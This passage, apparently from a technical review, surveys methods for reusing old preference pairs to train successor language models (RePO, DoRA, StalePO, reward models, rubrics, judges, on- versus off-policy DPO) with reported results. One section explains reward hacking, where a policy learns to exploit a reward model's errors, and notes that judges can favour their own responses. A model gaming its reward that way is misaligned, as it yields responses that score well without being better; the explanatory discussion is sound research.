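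Computing the divergence exactly would require many new continuations from the source model. Kim, Cho and colleagues instead use the rest of the recorded response as a single sample. If the response ends at step $T$, they replace the subtracted divergence with the average

$$\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_k)}{\mu(o_k)}$$

Suppose each remaining step has a probability of 0.8 under the source model and 0.4 under the policy. The average log ratio is then about −0.69, so the response scores lower than it would under DPO. If the source had also given each step 0.4, the average would be zero. The source's probabilities are fixed, so they have no gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. They affect the size of a pair's update to the policy but not its direction.

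Old datasets rarely record these probabilities, and recomputing them is awkward when the source and the policy use different tokenizers. Kim, Cho and colleagues therefore also offer a simplified version, RePO_det, which sets $\mu$ to 1, as if the source were certain to write each response. Only the policy's average log-probability then remains.

They tested RePO_det on Llama and Gemma models using mathematics solutions from Qwen models. For the main mathematics dataset, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones gave about 69,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of problems that two Llama 3.1 8B models solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and on MATH, a harder set.

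| | Base, GSM8K | Base, MATH | Instruct, GSM8K | Instruct, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 10.1 | 82.0 | 42.2 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 13.5 | 77.6 | 34.6 |
| KTO | 61.6 | 19.5 | 84.6 | 42.8 |
| RePO_det | 62.2 | 21.3 | 80.4 | 46.5 |

DPO lowered the instruction-tuned model's scores on both MATH and GSM8K, while RePO_det raised its MATH score and slightly lowered its GSM8K score. On Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, RePO_det matched or beat DPO on most of five mathematics benchmarks. Whether another family's pairs help or hurt can therefore depend on the training method.

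RePO_det does not use the source's probabilities, so these experiments do not show that correcting for them helps across model families. In a separate test with Qwen models, where those probabilities were available, the full method scored 36.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.0% for RePO_det and 23.9% for DPO. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came without the source's probabilities. KTO, an older method that learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, also did well without them. The mathematics labels record whether an answer is correct, so they should stay valid for longer than judgements of style or helpfulness.

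### Robust training on shifted data

*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses datasets that mix responses from people and several models. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the dataset. Robust optimization instead minimises the loss on the worst dataset within a chosen distance of the real one, so that the policy does not fail badly if the real data are unrepresentative. In effect, it gives exponentially more weight to pairs with a high loss. Wrongly labelled pairs tend to have high losses, so a few of them can dominate training.

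Their method, DoRA, limits this by first training classifiers to recognise responses from the distribution the developer wants to match. In the experiments, this meant telling the dataset's preferred responses from the rest. DoRA turns the classifiers' outputs into a factor $h(z)$ for each example $z$, which is larger when its responses resemble the target. With $\ell(z)$ for the ordinary loss on that example, it minimises

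$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\big(h(z)\,\ell(z)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly training concentrates on high-loss pairs. When $\lambda$ is 1 and both pairs have an $h$ of 1, a pair with a loss of 2.0 gets about 4.5 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.5. If the classifier lowers the higher-loss pair's $h$ to 0.25, that pair gets a quarter of the other's weight.

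DoRA's gains over DPO were modest. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and had GPT-4o compare its responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The win rate rose from 72.9% with DPO to 75.4% with DoRA. For Mistral 7B it rose from 74.8% to 75.4%, within the reported variation, and a simpler method designed to handle wrong labels reached 77.8%. On UltraFeedback, DoRA slightly lowered the score of a DPO variant that ranks several responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because UltraFeedback's preferred responses come from many models, which makes the target harder to recognise.

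DoRA also requires rough information about where each response came from, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge may be missing for older datasets. A more basic problem for reuse is the choice of target. The Llama model trained with plain DPO already beat HH-RLHF's preferred responses nearly three times in four, so a classifier that favours text resembling those responses would favour the style of a weaker model. A developer could instead target responses that meet its current standards, but would first have to collect them.

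### Training on stale pairs with StalePO

None of these changes to DPO directly addresses the case where the preferred response is worse than the successor's own response. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO changes how much each pair counts but keeps DPO's objective, which depends only on the margin between the two responses. Dhaipule and colleagues designed StalePO for pairs whose preferred response is worse overall but still better in some respect.

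Let $y_b$ be the current model's own response, and let $Q_k(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ on dimension $k$, such as accuracy or style. Dhaipule and colleagues call a dataset stale if, for a non-negligible share of its pairs, there is a small set of dimensions $S$ such that

$$Q_k(x,y_w) > Q_k(x,y_b)\;\text{ for } k\in S, \qquad Q_k(x,y_w) < Q_k(x,y_b)\;\text{ for } k\notin S$$

Edited translations often fit this description because editors correct the machine's text and rarely start over. In Amazon's Hindi data, 55% of the edited translations were closer in wording to the old system's output, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The editors kept much of the old system's phrasing but fixed faults that the new model still had, such as vocabulary more formal than the style guide allowed.

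Dhaipule and colleagues give three reasons why DPO fails on such pairs. It can raise the probability of the edited translation, although the model's own is better overall. It has no term to protect the model's own translation, which is not in the pair. And it adds up changes over the whole text, so it has no means of controlling the few words that need to change. StalePO's loss has a part for each problem:

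$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(\tilde r_w) - \sigma(\tilde r_w - \tilde r_l) + \lambda\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\Big)$$

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\big[\log\rho(y) + \alpha K(y)\big]$$

Here $\tilde r_w$ and $\tilde r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights that the developer chooses.

The two $\sigma$ terms tend to lower both responses' scores, the rejected one's more. At the start both scores are zero, and the gradient lowers only the rejected response's score. Once that score has fallen to −1, the gradient also lowers the preferred response's score, but at about a quarter of the rate. The model can therefore learn from the difference between the responses without moving towards either. The loss does not guarantee the direction of every update.

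The term with $\lambda$ is an anchor that is zero as long as the model's own response $y_b$ stays at least as likely as it was before training. If the probability of $y_b$ halves, the loss rises by $0.69\lambda$, and training pushes the probability back up. The developer has to sample $y_b$ from the new model for each prompt, but nobody has to label it.

$K(y)$ adds up, token by token, how far the policy's predictions have moved from the reference model's. As training pushes the scores down, it also holds $K$ down, which discourages the policy from concentrating its predictions on a few words. Ren and Sutherland called this kind of concentration the squeezing effect.

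Dhaipule and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on corrections of older systems' translations from English. They used about 24,000 examples for Hindi and 10,000 for Turkish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked 5,000 new segments in each language for seven kinds of fault, including errors of accuracy, style and fluency. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven checks. For Hindi, the team also trained models with only some parts of the loss:

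| Training on the Hindi corrections | Change in segments passing all checks (points) |
|---|---|
| Imitating the edited translations | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.2 |
| DPO with token-level term | +0.5 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three parts) | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. For Turkish, StalePO gained 4.6 points in the automatic check, while DPO again made no real difference.

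The table supports combining the parts, although the downward push and the anchor already gained 7.4 points together. Each method was trained once, so the figures do not show how much results would vary between runs. Amazon's policy also prevented the team from publishing the pass rates. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 14.9-point rise removed most of the remaining failures or only a few.

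For Hindi, the share of segments passing the style check rose by 20.9 points and fluency by 16.5, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the automatic check and 3.5 in the human one. Dhaipule and colleagues found that the model simplified some translations too much, and that most of the additional errors the translators marked were minor passages left untranslated. The accuracy score did not fall for Turkish.

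DPO failed here, whereas Geng and colleagues obtained gains from weak pairs, probably because their pairs differed more clearly. They found that gains grew with the quality gap between the two responses until the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale. An edited translation may differ from the original by only a few words. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can go wrong when the model represents the two responses similarly.

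StalePO's large gain also depended on choosing the right corrections. For Hindi, a classifier kept only edits that modernised the style or fixed punctuation, areas where the new model was weak. The Turkish data had no such filter, and the gain was less than a third as large. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, since the Turkish dataset was smaller and the model translated into Turkish better to begin with. A developer that wants to filter its old pairs this way must first judge some of the new model's output to find where it is still weak.

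Dhaipule and colleagues state that StalePO cannot help when the new model is better on every dimension, and that imitation is more suitable when the edited responses are better throughout. They expect StalePO to be useful beyond translation but have not tested it on other tasks. Translation suits the method because the source text fixes the meaning and a style guide sets out many of the preferences. Old comparisons of essays or advice have neither, so it would be harder to identify which of the old preferences a new model still needs to learn.

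## The case for keeping old preferences in a reward model

StalePO and the other methods for reusing old pairs train the new model on text that an older model wrote. A developer can avoid this by training a reward model on the old pairs. The new model then learns from its own responses, which the reward model scores in place of annotators, although those scores are still based on the old human judgements.

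*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods have a weakness, since DPO uses human labels but only on a fixed set of responses, while RLHF uses the policy's own responses but relies on a reward model's estimates of their quality. When models were trained on HH-RLHF with DPO, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising while the quality of the model's own responses peaked and then fell. With reinforcement learning against a reward model, score and quality rose together. Training was more stable, but the results were not clearly better. With tuned settings, DPO's responses beat the starting model's 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

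### The relabelling procedure

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, set out a common version of the procedure:

1. Fit a reward model to the existing preference pairs.
2. Sample several responses from the new model to each prompt in a set, which may be a new set. Lin and colleagues sampled eight.
3. Score every response, and pair the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.
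4. Train the new model on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), for example, compares each response's score with the average score for that prompt and makes above-average responses more likely.

In the Euro 2024 example, eight samples from the successor include both a long correct answer (A) and a short correct answer (B) about 94% of the time, which provides the comparison that the old pair lacked. This helps only if the reward model scores B above A, and no annotator compared those two.

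Only text passes between the two models in steps 2 and 3, so they can have different tokenizers. A developer that has kept the pairs can also refit the reward model on a newer base model. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on roughly 100,000 examples in about 36 hours on one A100 processor.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

A developer that has only used DPO also has a reward model of a kind. DPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so the old policy and its reference model can be used to score any new response $y$ as $\beta\log\rho(y)$. This score is called the implicit reward, whereas an explicit reward model has a separate output layer for the score.

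Lin and colleagues tested whether explicit or implicit reward models transfer better to other datasets. They trained both kinds from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on three preference datasets, then measured how often each ranked the preferred response higher. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. For example, both versions of Gemma 2B trained on HH-RLHF scored 70.8% on held-out pairs, but on the other datasets the explicit one scored 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%.

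Those datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also used Gemma 2B to test each difference separately. To vary the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. This resembles replacing the model that wrote the data with a successor. To vary the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. The implicit model did worse in both tests.

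The explicit reward model also worked better for relabelling. DPO on UltraFeedback raised Gemma 2B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two rounds of relabelling raised it further, to 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one. Both models had learned from the same pairs, so the extra gain required no new preference labels, although it did use new prompts.

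Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation. Let $h(y)$ be the vector with which the network represents a response. If training changes only the output layer, one step on a pair changes an explicit model's score for another response $y'$ in proportion to

$$h(y')\cdot\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big]$$

Training on a preference pair raises the score of another response $y'$ if the network represents $y'$ as more like the preferred response than the rejected one. These representations largely capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response scores higher too. An implicit reward model's score also depends on which tokens the responses share, and training can lower the score of such a paraphrase.

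They demonstrated this with hand-written responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. They then trained both kinds on UltraFeedback from six language models and found a more mixed picture:

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
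|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit reward model is therefore the safer choice when a successor gives similar answers in different words. It has no reliable advantage on new kinds of tasks, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining this reversal to future work.

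On a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B scores 55.4% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the best explicit reward model in the published comparison. Guessing would score 50%. The models had different training data, so the gap reflects more than the type of reward.

### When old reward models reduce the need for new labels

Huang and colleagues analyse another case, in which a developer has a budget for some new labels and an old reward model that is roughly right. In their theory, the old reward models help to choose which responses the annotators compare, rather than replacing the annotators.

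The analysis depends on a link between a policy's quality and its coverage. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's value under the true reward, after subtracting the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi) \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the largest possible reward $R$ divided by $\beta$. A policy of nearly the highest value must therefore also produce the responses that the best policy would. Without the penalty this fails, because two policies could earn almost the same reward by always giving different answers.

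When $R$ and $\beta$ are both 1, $\kappa$ is about 9.3, and a policy whose value is 0.1 below the best has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises $\kappa$ to about 485 million, which makes the bound useless in practice. The bound supports the general strategy of keeping old preferences better than it supports any particular estimate of savings.

The strategy begins by training one policy against each of $W$ old reward models, whose quality nobody needs to know in advance. A small share of the responses for annotation comes from ordinary online learning. The rest come from whichever policy currently has the highest estimated value, and the candidates include one computed from the new labels collected so far. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in value between the best policy and the best of those trained on old reward models. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors,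 the total shortfall over $T$ comparisons grows as

$$W\sqrt{T}\;\text{ while }\; T < \frac{W^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \sqrt{T}\;\text{ once } T \text{ is large enough}$$

The usual bound for online learning has an extra factor that grows with the variety of policies the model could learn. If the old reward models are good, using them avoids most of that increase early on. With a single reward model, and again ignoring constants, this early stage lasts for about 100 comparisons if $\Delta$ is 0.1 and 10,000 if it is 0.01. After that, the policy learned from new labels is used instead, so the old model's errors don't limit the final result.

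Huang and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on news summaries with T5-small, a model of 80 million parameters, using a reward model in place of human annotators. After three rounds, the policy beat one trained without transfer in 54.0% of comparisons. By the third round, the algorithm had gone back to sampling from the model being trained, as the theory predicts. The old "reward models" were two automatic measures of similarity to a reference summary and two larger T5 models, so the experiment does not show that a reward model fitted to a predecessor's human comparisons saves labels.

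### Language-model judges with instructions

Written instructions can also preserve human judgement. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a prompt, two responses and principles from a written list, and picks the response that better follows the principles. According to Lambert, the two responses came from an earlier RLHF dataset, so Anthropic kept old texts and replaced the labels.

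A developer can revise a judge's instructions and relabel everything, whereas an ordinary reward model has the old standards fixed in its parameters. This matters because people can reasonably rank the same two responses differently under different criteria, as *RewardAnything* (2025) argues. For example, OpenAI gave InstructGPT's annotators two different orders of priority, and a judge could apply either one to the same pairs.

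People still have to write the principles, decide which takes priority when they conflict, and check the judge's decisions. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias. Some judges also favour their own responses over other models', which could distort training if the successor is closely related to the judge.

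Old human preferences can also improve a judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels to train smaller judges, which then compared new stories written by the models being trained. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the large judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, so the votes evidently reflected tastes that the general-purpose model had not learned.

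Judges that were more accurate on old stories were not reliably more useful. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered immediately, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with them had lower peak ratings. Those ratings came from the 32-billion-parameter judge, not from readers.

### Written scoring criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt, which a language model checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call rubrics "reusable reward functions". If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the simplest version of the reward is

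$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for the Euro 2024 question might look like this, with their weights for essential, important and optional criteria. Answers C and D are the old pair, and both are short.

| Criterion and weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Spain (1.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives Berlin and 14 July (0.7) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
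| Takes one sentence (0.3) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The rubric ranks C above D, as NVIDIA's annotators did, and B above A, but only because somebody decided that brevity mattered and included it in the criteria.

Experts need not write every rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which scores responses against criteria written by doctors. The model scored 34.8% after training with human-written rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers. It scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers, and 23.9% when the reward came from a judge with no rubric. The reference answers still had to come from experts or a stronger model. In the main experiments, one generic rubric for all prompts also worked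 less well than a separate rubric for each, so new kinds of prompt require new criteria.

Old preference pairs can supply some of those criteria. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a method in which a language model proposes criteria to explain known preferences between responses. The method keeps a rubric only if judging by it reproduces the human labels. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar check to tasks involving images, then merges related criteria into a compact set. The check matters because a plausible criterion may not be the one that people used. *C2* (2026) found that rubrics a judge wrote for itself made its decisions worse. Even a faithful rubric can contain only the distinctions present in the old pairs, so a rubric drawn from C and D would probably not include tournament history.

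Rubrics also go out of date. Once every response meets every criterion, all responses receive a reward of 1 and the policy can learn nothing more from the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's responses. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. A language model can propose the new criteria, but people still have to decide whether users care about a newly noticed difference.

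### How a new policy can exploit an old score

The main objection, which applies equally to reward models, judges and rubrics, is that training favors responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.4 too high. The relabelling procedure would label that response as preferred, even though it is no better than the others. If the errors have a common cause, such as a bias toward long answers, the policy learns to write whatever triggers them. This is called reward hacking, or over-optimization.

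The penalty for moving away from the reference model, the usual safeguard, may protect a successor less well. A successor normally has its own reference model, so the penalty keeps it near its own writing style, which the old reward model may never have been trained on. How quickly the old reward model's accuracy falls on later models' responses has to be measured.

He and colleagues try to limit the problem by keeping the old pairs in training alongside the scores. Their method, Ultra-DPO, adds a second term to the DPO objective, in which the policy's current implicit reward scores the policy's own new responses. On HH-RLHF, its win rate against the starting model was 87.8%, higher than with DPO or GRPO. With half of the human labels, it also beat every other method trained on all of them. Reward hacking returned when they weakened the penalty on the new responses too much. He and colleagues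 had also first fine-tuned the model on HH-RLHF's preferred responses, which brought its writing close to the old data, whereas a stronger successor's writing would start further from that data.

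## Results of training a model directly on another model's preference pairs

Three studies from 2024, led by Tajwar, Tang and Xu, did much to establish the belief that a model learns more from comparisons of its own responses (on-policy data) than from comparisons of another model's. Tajwar and colleagues argued that even mediocre responses are preferable if the model being trained wrote them. Li and Khashabi (2025) reviewed this literature in *SIMPLEMIX* and found conflicting results. In Tang's results, the advantage of on-policy data was smallest on general chat requests. Other groups, including the Tülu 3 team, saw little gain from on-policy data or even a loss. Li and Khashabi also object that some of the studies, including Xu's, compared PPO with DPO, so the algorithm changed along with the data.

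Later studies kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the pairs. Their results still range from a large loss to a large gain.

### A smaller model's pairs in seven languages

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, translated 20,000 requests from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data into six European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each request, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response about two standard deviations below the average score became the rejected one. They then trained EuroLLM on these pairs with DPO, once for each language and once on all seven together. On EuroEval, which tests reading, knowledge and reasoning, EuroLLM scored higher than before training in 10 of 14 comparisons, by up to 3.6 points.

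Zhang, Basirat and Elliott repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a model a third of the size. This time the largest gain was 1.7 points, and several scores fell slightly. They conclude that the source of the responses, not their quality, explains the difference.

The gap is much less striking in the runs that used all the languages together:

| Change in EuroEval score (points) | EuroLLM's own pairs | aya-3B's pairs |
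|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The average gain is 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own pairs and 0.2 with aya-3B's. The experiment can't show whether this difference comes from the pairs' source or their quality. aya-3B starts with lower scores than EuroLLM in all seven languages, and it sampled its responses at a temperature of 0.1, against 0.7 for EuroLLM. A low temperature makes a model's samples more alike, so aya-3B's pairs probably contained less contrast.

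When a weaker model wrote the data, preference pairs are much safer to train on than the model's best responses. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on aya-3B's highest-scoring responses in all languages lowered its score in every language, by 3.4 to 10.3 points. In the same setting, DPO on aya-3B's pairs never lowered the score by more than 0.7 points.

The team also tried even fresher data by having EuroLLM write new responses throughout training. On the Danish tests, this left the model within 0.2 points of its starting score, while training on the fixed set of its own pairs raised the score by about 0.6. They suspect that constant training against the reward model amplified that model's errors. They call the result suggestive because it covers one language and used 16 responses per request instead of 64.

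### How the answer changes during training

Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from its own responses. Sun and colleagues explain this difference by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model rarely writes a good response, so comparing its own samples reveals little about what a good one looks like. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes fairly good responses, and the quality of the data matters more than its variety.

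They also propose a test to determine which stage a model is in. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the current model with each of two from the existing dataset. If the dataset's responses win more often across all prompts, the model is in the first stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise, it should train on its own responses.

The table shows the test's result and the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate that followed. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, labeled both kinds of pair.

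| Model | Comparisons won by its own responses | Win rate before | Change with UltraFeedback | Change with own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 40% | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback | 66% | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr after a round on its own pairs | 58% | 13.7% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
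| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 5.4% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | 1.8% | −0.5 | −0.8 |

(Sun and colleagues print the formula for the first column with the two counts swapped. The reading here follows their algorithm and the stages they assign.)

Across five models and two rounds of DPO, the test correctly identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of those pairs. For Pythia, the test correctly identified UltraFeedback as the better data, but training on either kind of data made the model worse.

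UltraFeedback differs from a model's own responses in quality and variety as well as in source. To separate these factors, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama's responses were better than UltraFeedback's on average but less varied. At the start of training, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, almost exactly as much as Zephyr's own pairs did. Whether Llama or Zephyr wrote the responses made no visible difference, and UltraFeedback's larger gain is probably due to its greater variety.

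After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's length-corrected win rate rose 8.6 points with Llama's pairs and 12.5 points with its own. Since Llama was the somewhat stronger model, the gap seems to reflect an advantage of on-policy data. But the gap depends on the length correction, which is used because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Without it, both versions of Zephyr have a win rate of about 37%.

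The stage depends on both the model and the dataset, so the same successor can be in the first stage relative to one old dataset and in the second relative to another. A finished successor will normally write better responses than its predecessor, which under the test would mean collecting fresh data. But preference training starts from an earlier checkpoint that has only had supervised fine-tuning. That checkpoint's responses may still be worse than the finished predecessor's, in which case the old pairs could be useful for a first round.

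The order of the rounds made a large difference for Zephyr. It reached 33.3% when trained on UltraFeedback and then on its own pairs, but only 22.2% in the reverse order and 19.2% after two rounds on its own pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best with two rounds on its own pairs, reaching 44.5%, compared with 40.6% when UltraFeedback came first.

### Differences between tasks, and mixtures of both kinds

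Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the fine-tuned precursor of Tülu 3 8B on the same UltraFeedback prompts. One set of preference pairs used UltraFeedback's responses and the other used the model's own, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labelled both. The source of the responses made little difference overall. Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 24.4% to 27.9% with UltraFeedback's responses and to 27.3% with its own. The Tülu model's win rate rose from 8.5% to 14.2% and 15.2%, respectively.

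The results behind these averages varied by task. Llama's win rate was 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding when it was trained on its own pairs rather than UltraFeedback's. UltraFeedback's pairs gave a win rate 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found that longer answers did not explain the pattern. They suggest that on-policy data helps most where an answer is objectively right or wrong, while open-ended requests have many good answers, and a pool of different models is more likely to include them. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts in total, so the smaller differences rest on few examples.

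Their method, SimpleMix, draws responses from the two sources with equal probability and changes nothing else. With the total number of pairs held constant, it beat either source alone:

| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Tülu 3 8B precursor | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| UltraFeedback's responses | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| Own responses | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Hybrid of Song and colleagues | 18.1% | 27.9% |
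| SimpleMix | 20.6% | 29.4% |

SimpleMix also had the best average on eight other benchmarks for both models, and it again did best with a second dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. A developer could apparently replace half of its new responses with old ones and get a better model. The hybrid in the fourth row, which leaves its new responses unlabelled, achieved more than half of SimpleMix's improvement over UltraFeedback alone for the Tülu model, but almost none of it for Llama.

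However, the old half of this mixture was unusually good because UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Responses from a single predecessor would be less varied. Li and Khashabi tried to get the same variety from Llama by raising the sampling temperature or asking it for different answers. Both methods made the responses worse, and no version scored above 27%.

They also trained on subsets of UltraFeedback, ranking pairs by the total reward of the two responses, how likely Llama was to write them, the gap in their rewards, or how dissimilar they were. Ranking by total reward gave the best model at every size tested except the largest, half the data. The quality of old pairs was therefore a better basis for choosing them than their similarity to the new model's writing. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of Llama's own data improved the result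 further.

### The quality of the preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied response quality directly. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with the same Skywork reward model, and trained the Tülu 3 8B precursor on different pairs of them. With the worst response always rejected, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose with the quality of the preferred response, from 25.8% for the second-worst to 26.7% for the middle one, 30.9% for the second-best and 36.5% for the best. With the best response always preferred, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was rejected.

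Pairs with a wider quality gap between the two responses usually also have a better preferred response, so Pan and colleagues tested the two factors separately. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. The ranked responses came from several models, so these results don't separate the effect of a response's quality from the effect of which model wrote it.

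They then replaced some of the rejected responses with the model's own. Replacing 10% of them raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% did no better. This is discouraging for stale pairs, because their preferred responses are poor by the successor's standards and adding fresh rejected responses does not make up for that.

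Their theory suggests why. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which the preferred and rejected responses come. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy is $\pi_w$, the source of the preferred responses. Similarly, Pan and colleagues show that the gradient is approximately that of imitation when $\beta$ is small and the current policy keeps generating new rejected responses during training. In their experiment, this version of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the same preferred responses.

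The formula implies that the successor would largely learn to write like its predecessor if developers refreshed an old dataset by keeping its preferred responses and replacing the rejected ones with the successor's own responses.

### Weak responses with a wide gap between them

The same formula shows how a model can learn from a pair of weak responses. Training depends on the ratio of $\pi_w$ to $\pi_l$, which can be large even if neither distribution contains good responses. If a feature is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies its odds by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Real training stops well before that point, but the same kind of extrapolation led Llama to turn nearly every word into a heading.

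Geng and colleagues found that gains level off at a gap of about half a point using seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings, always preferring the larger model's response, and trained the Tülu 3 8B precursor separately on each one. The Tülu model got worse when trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in those pairs were much better than its own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour.

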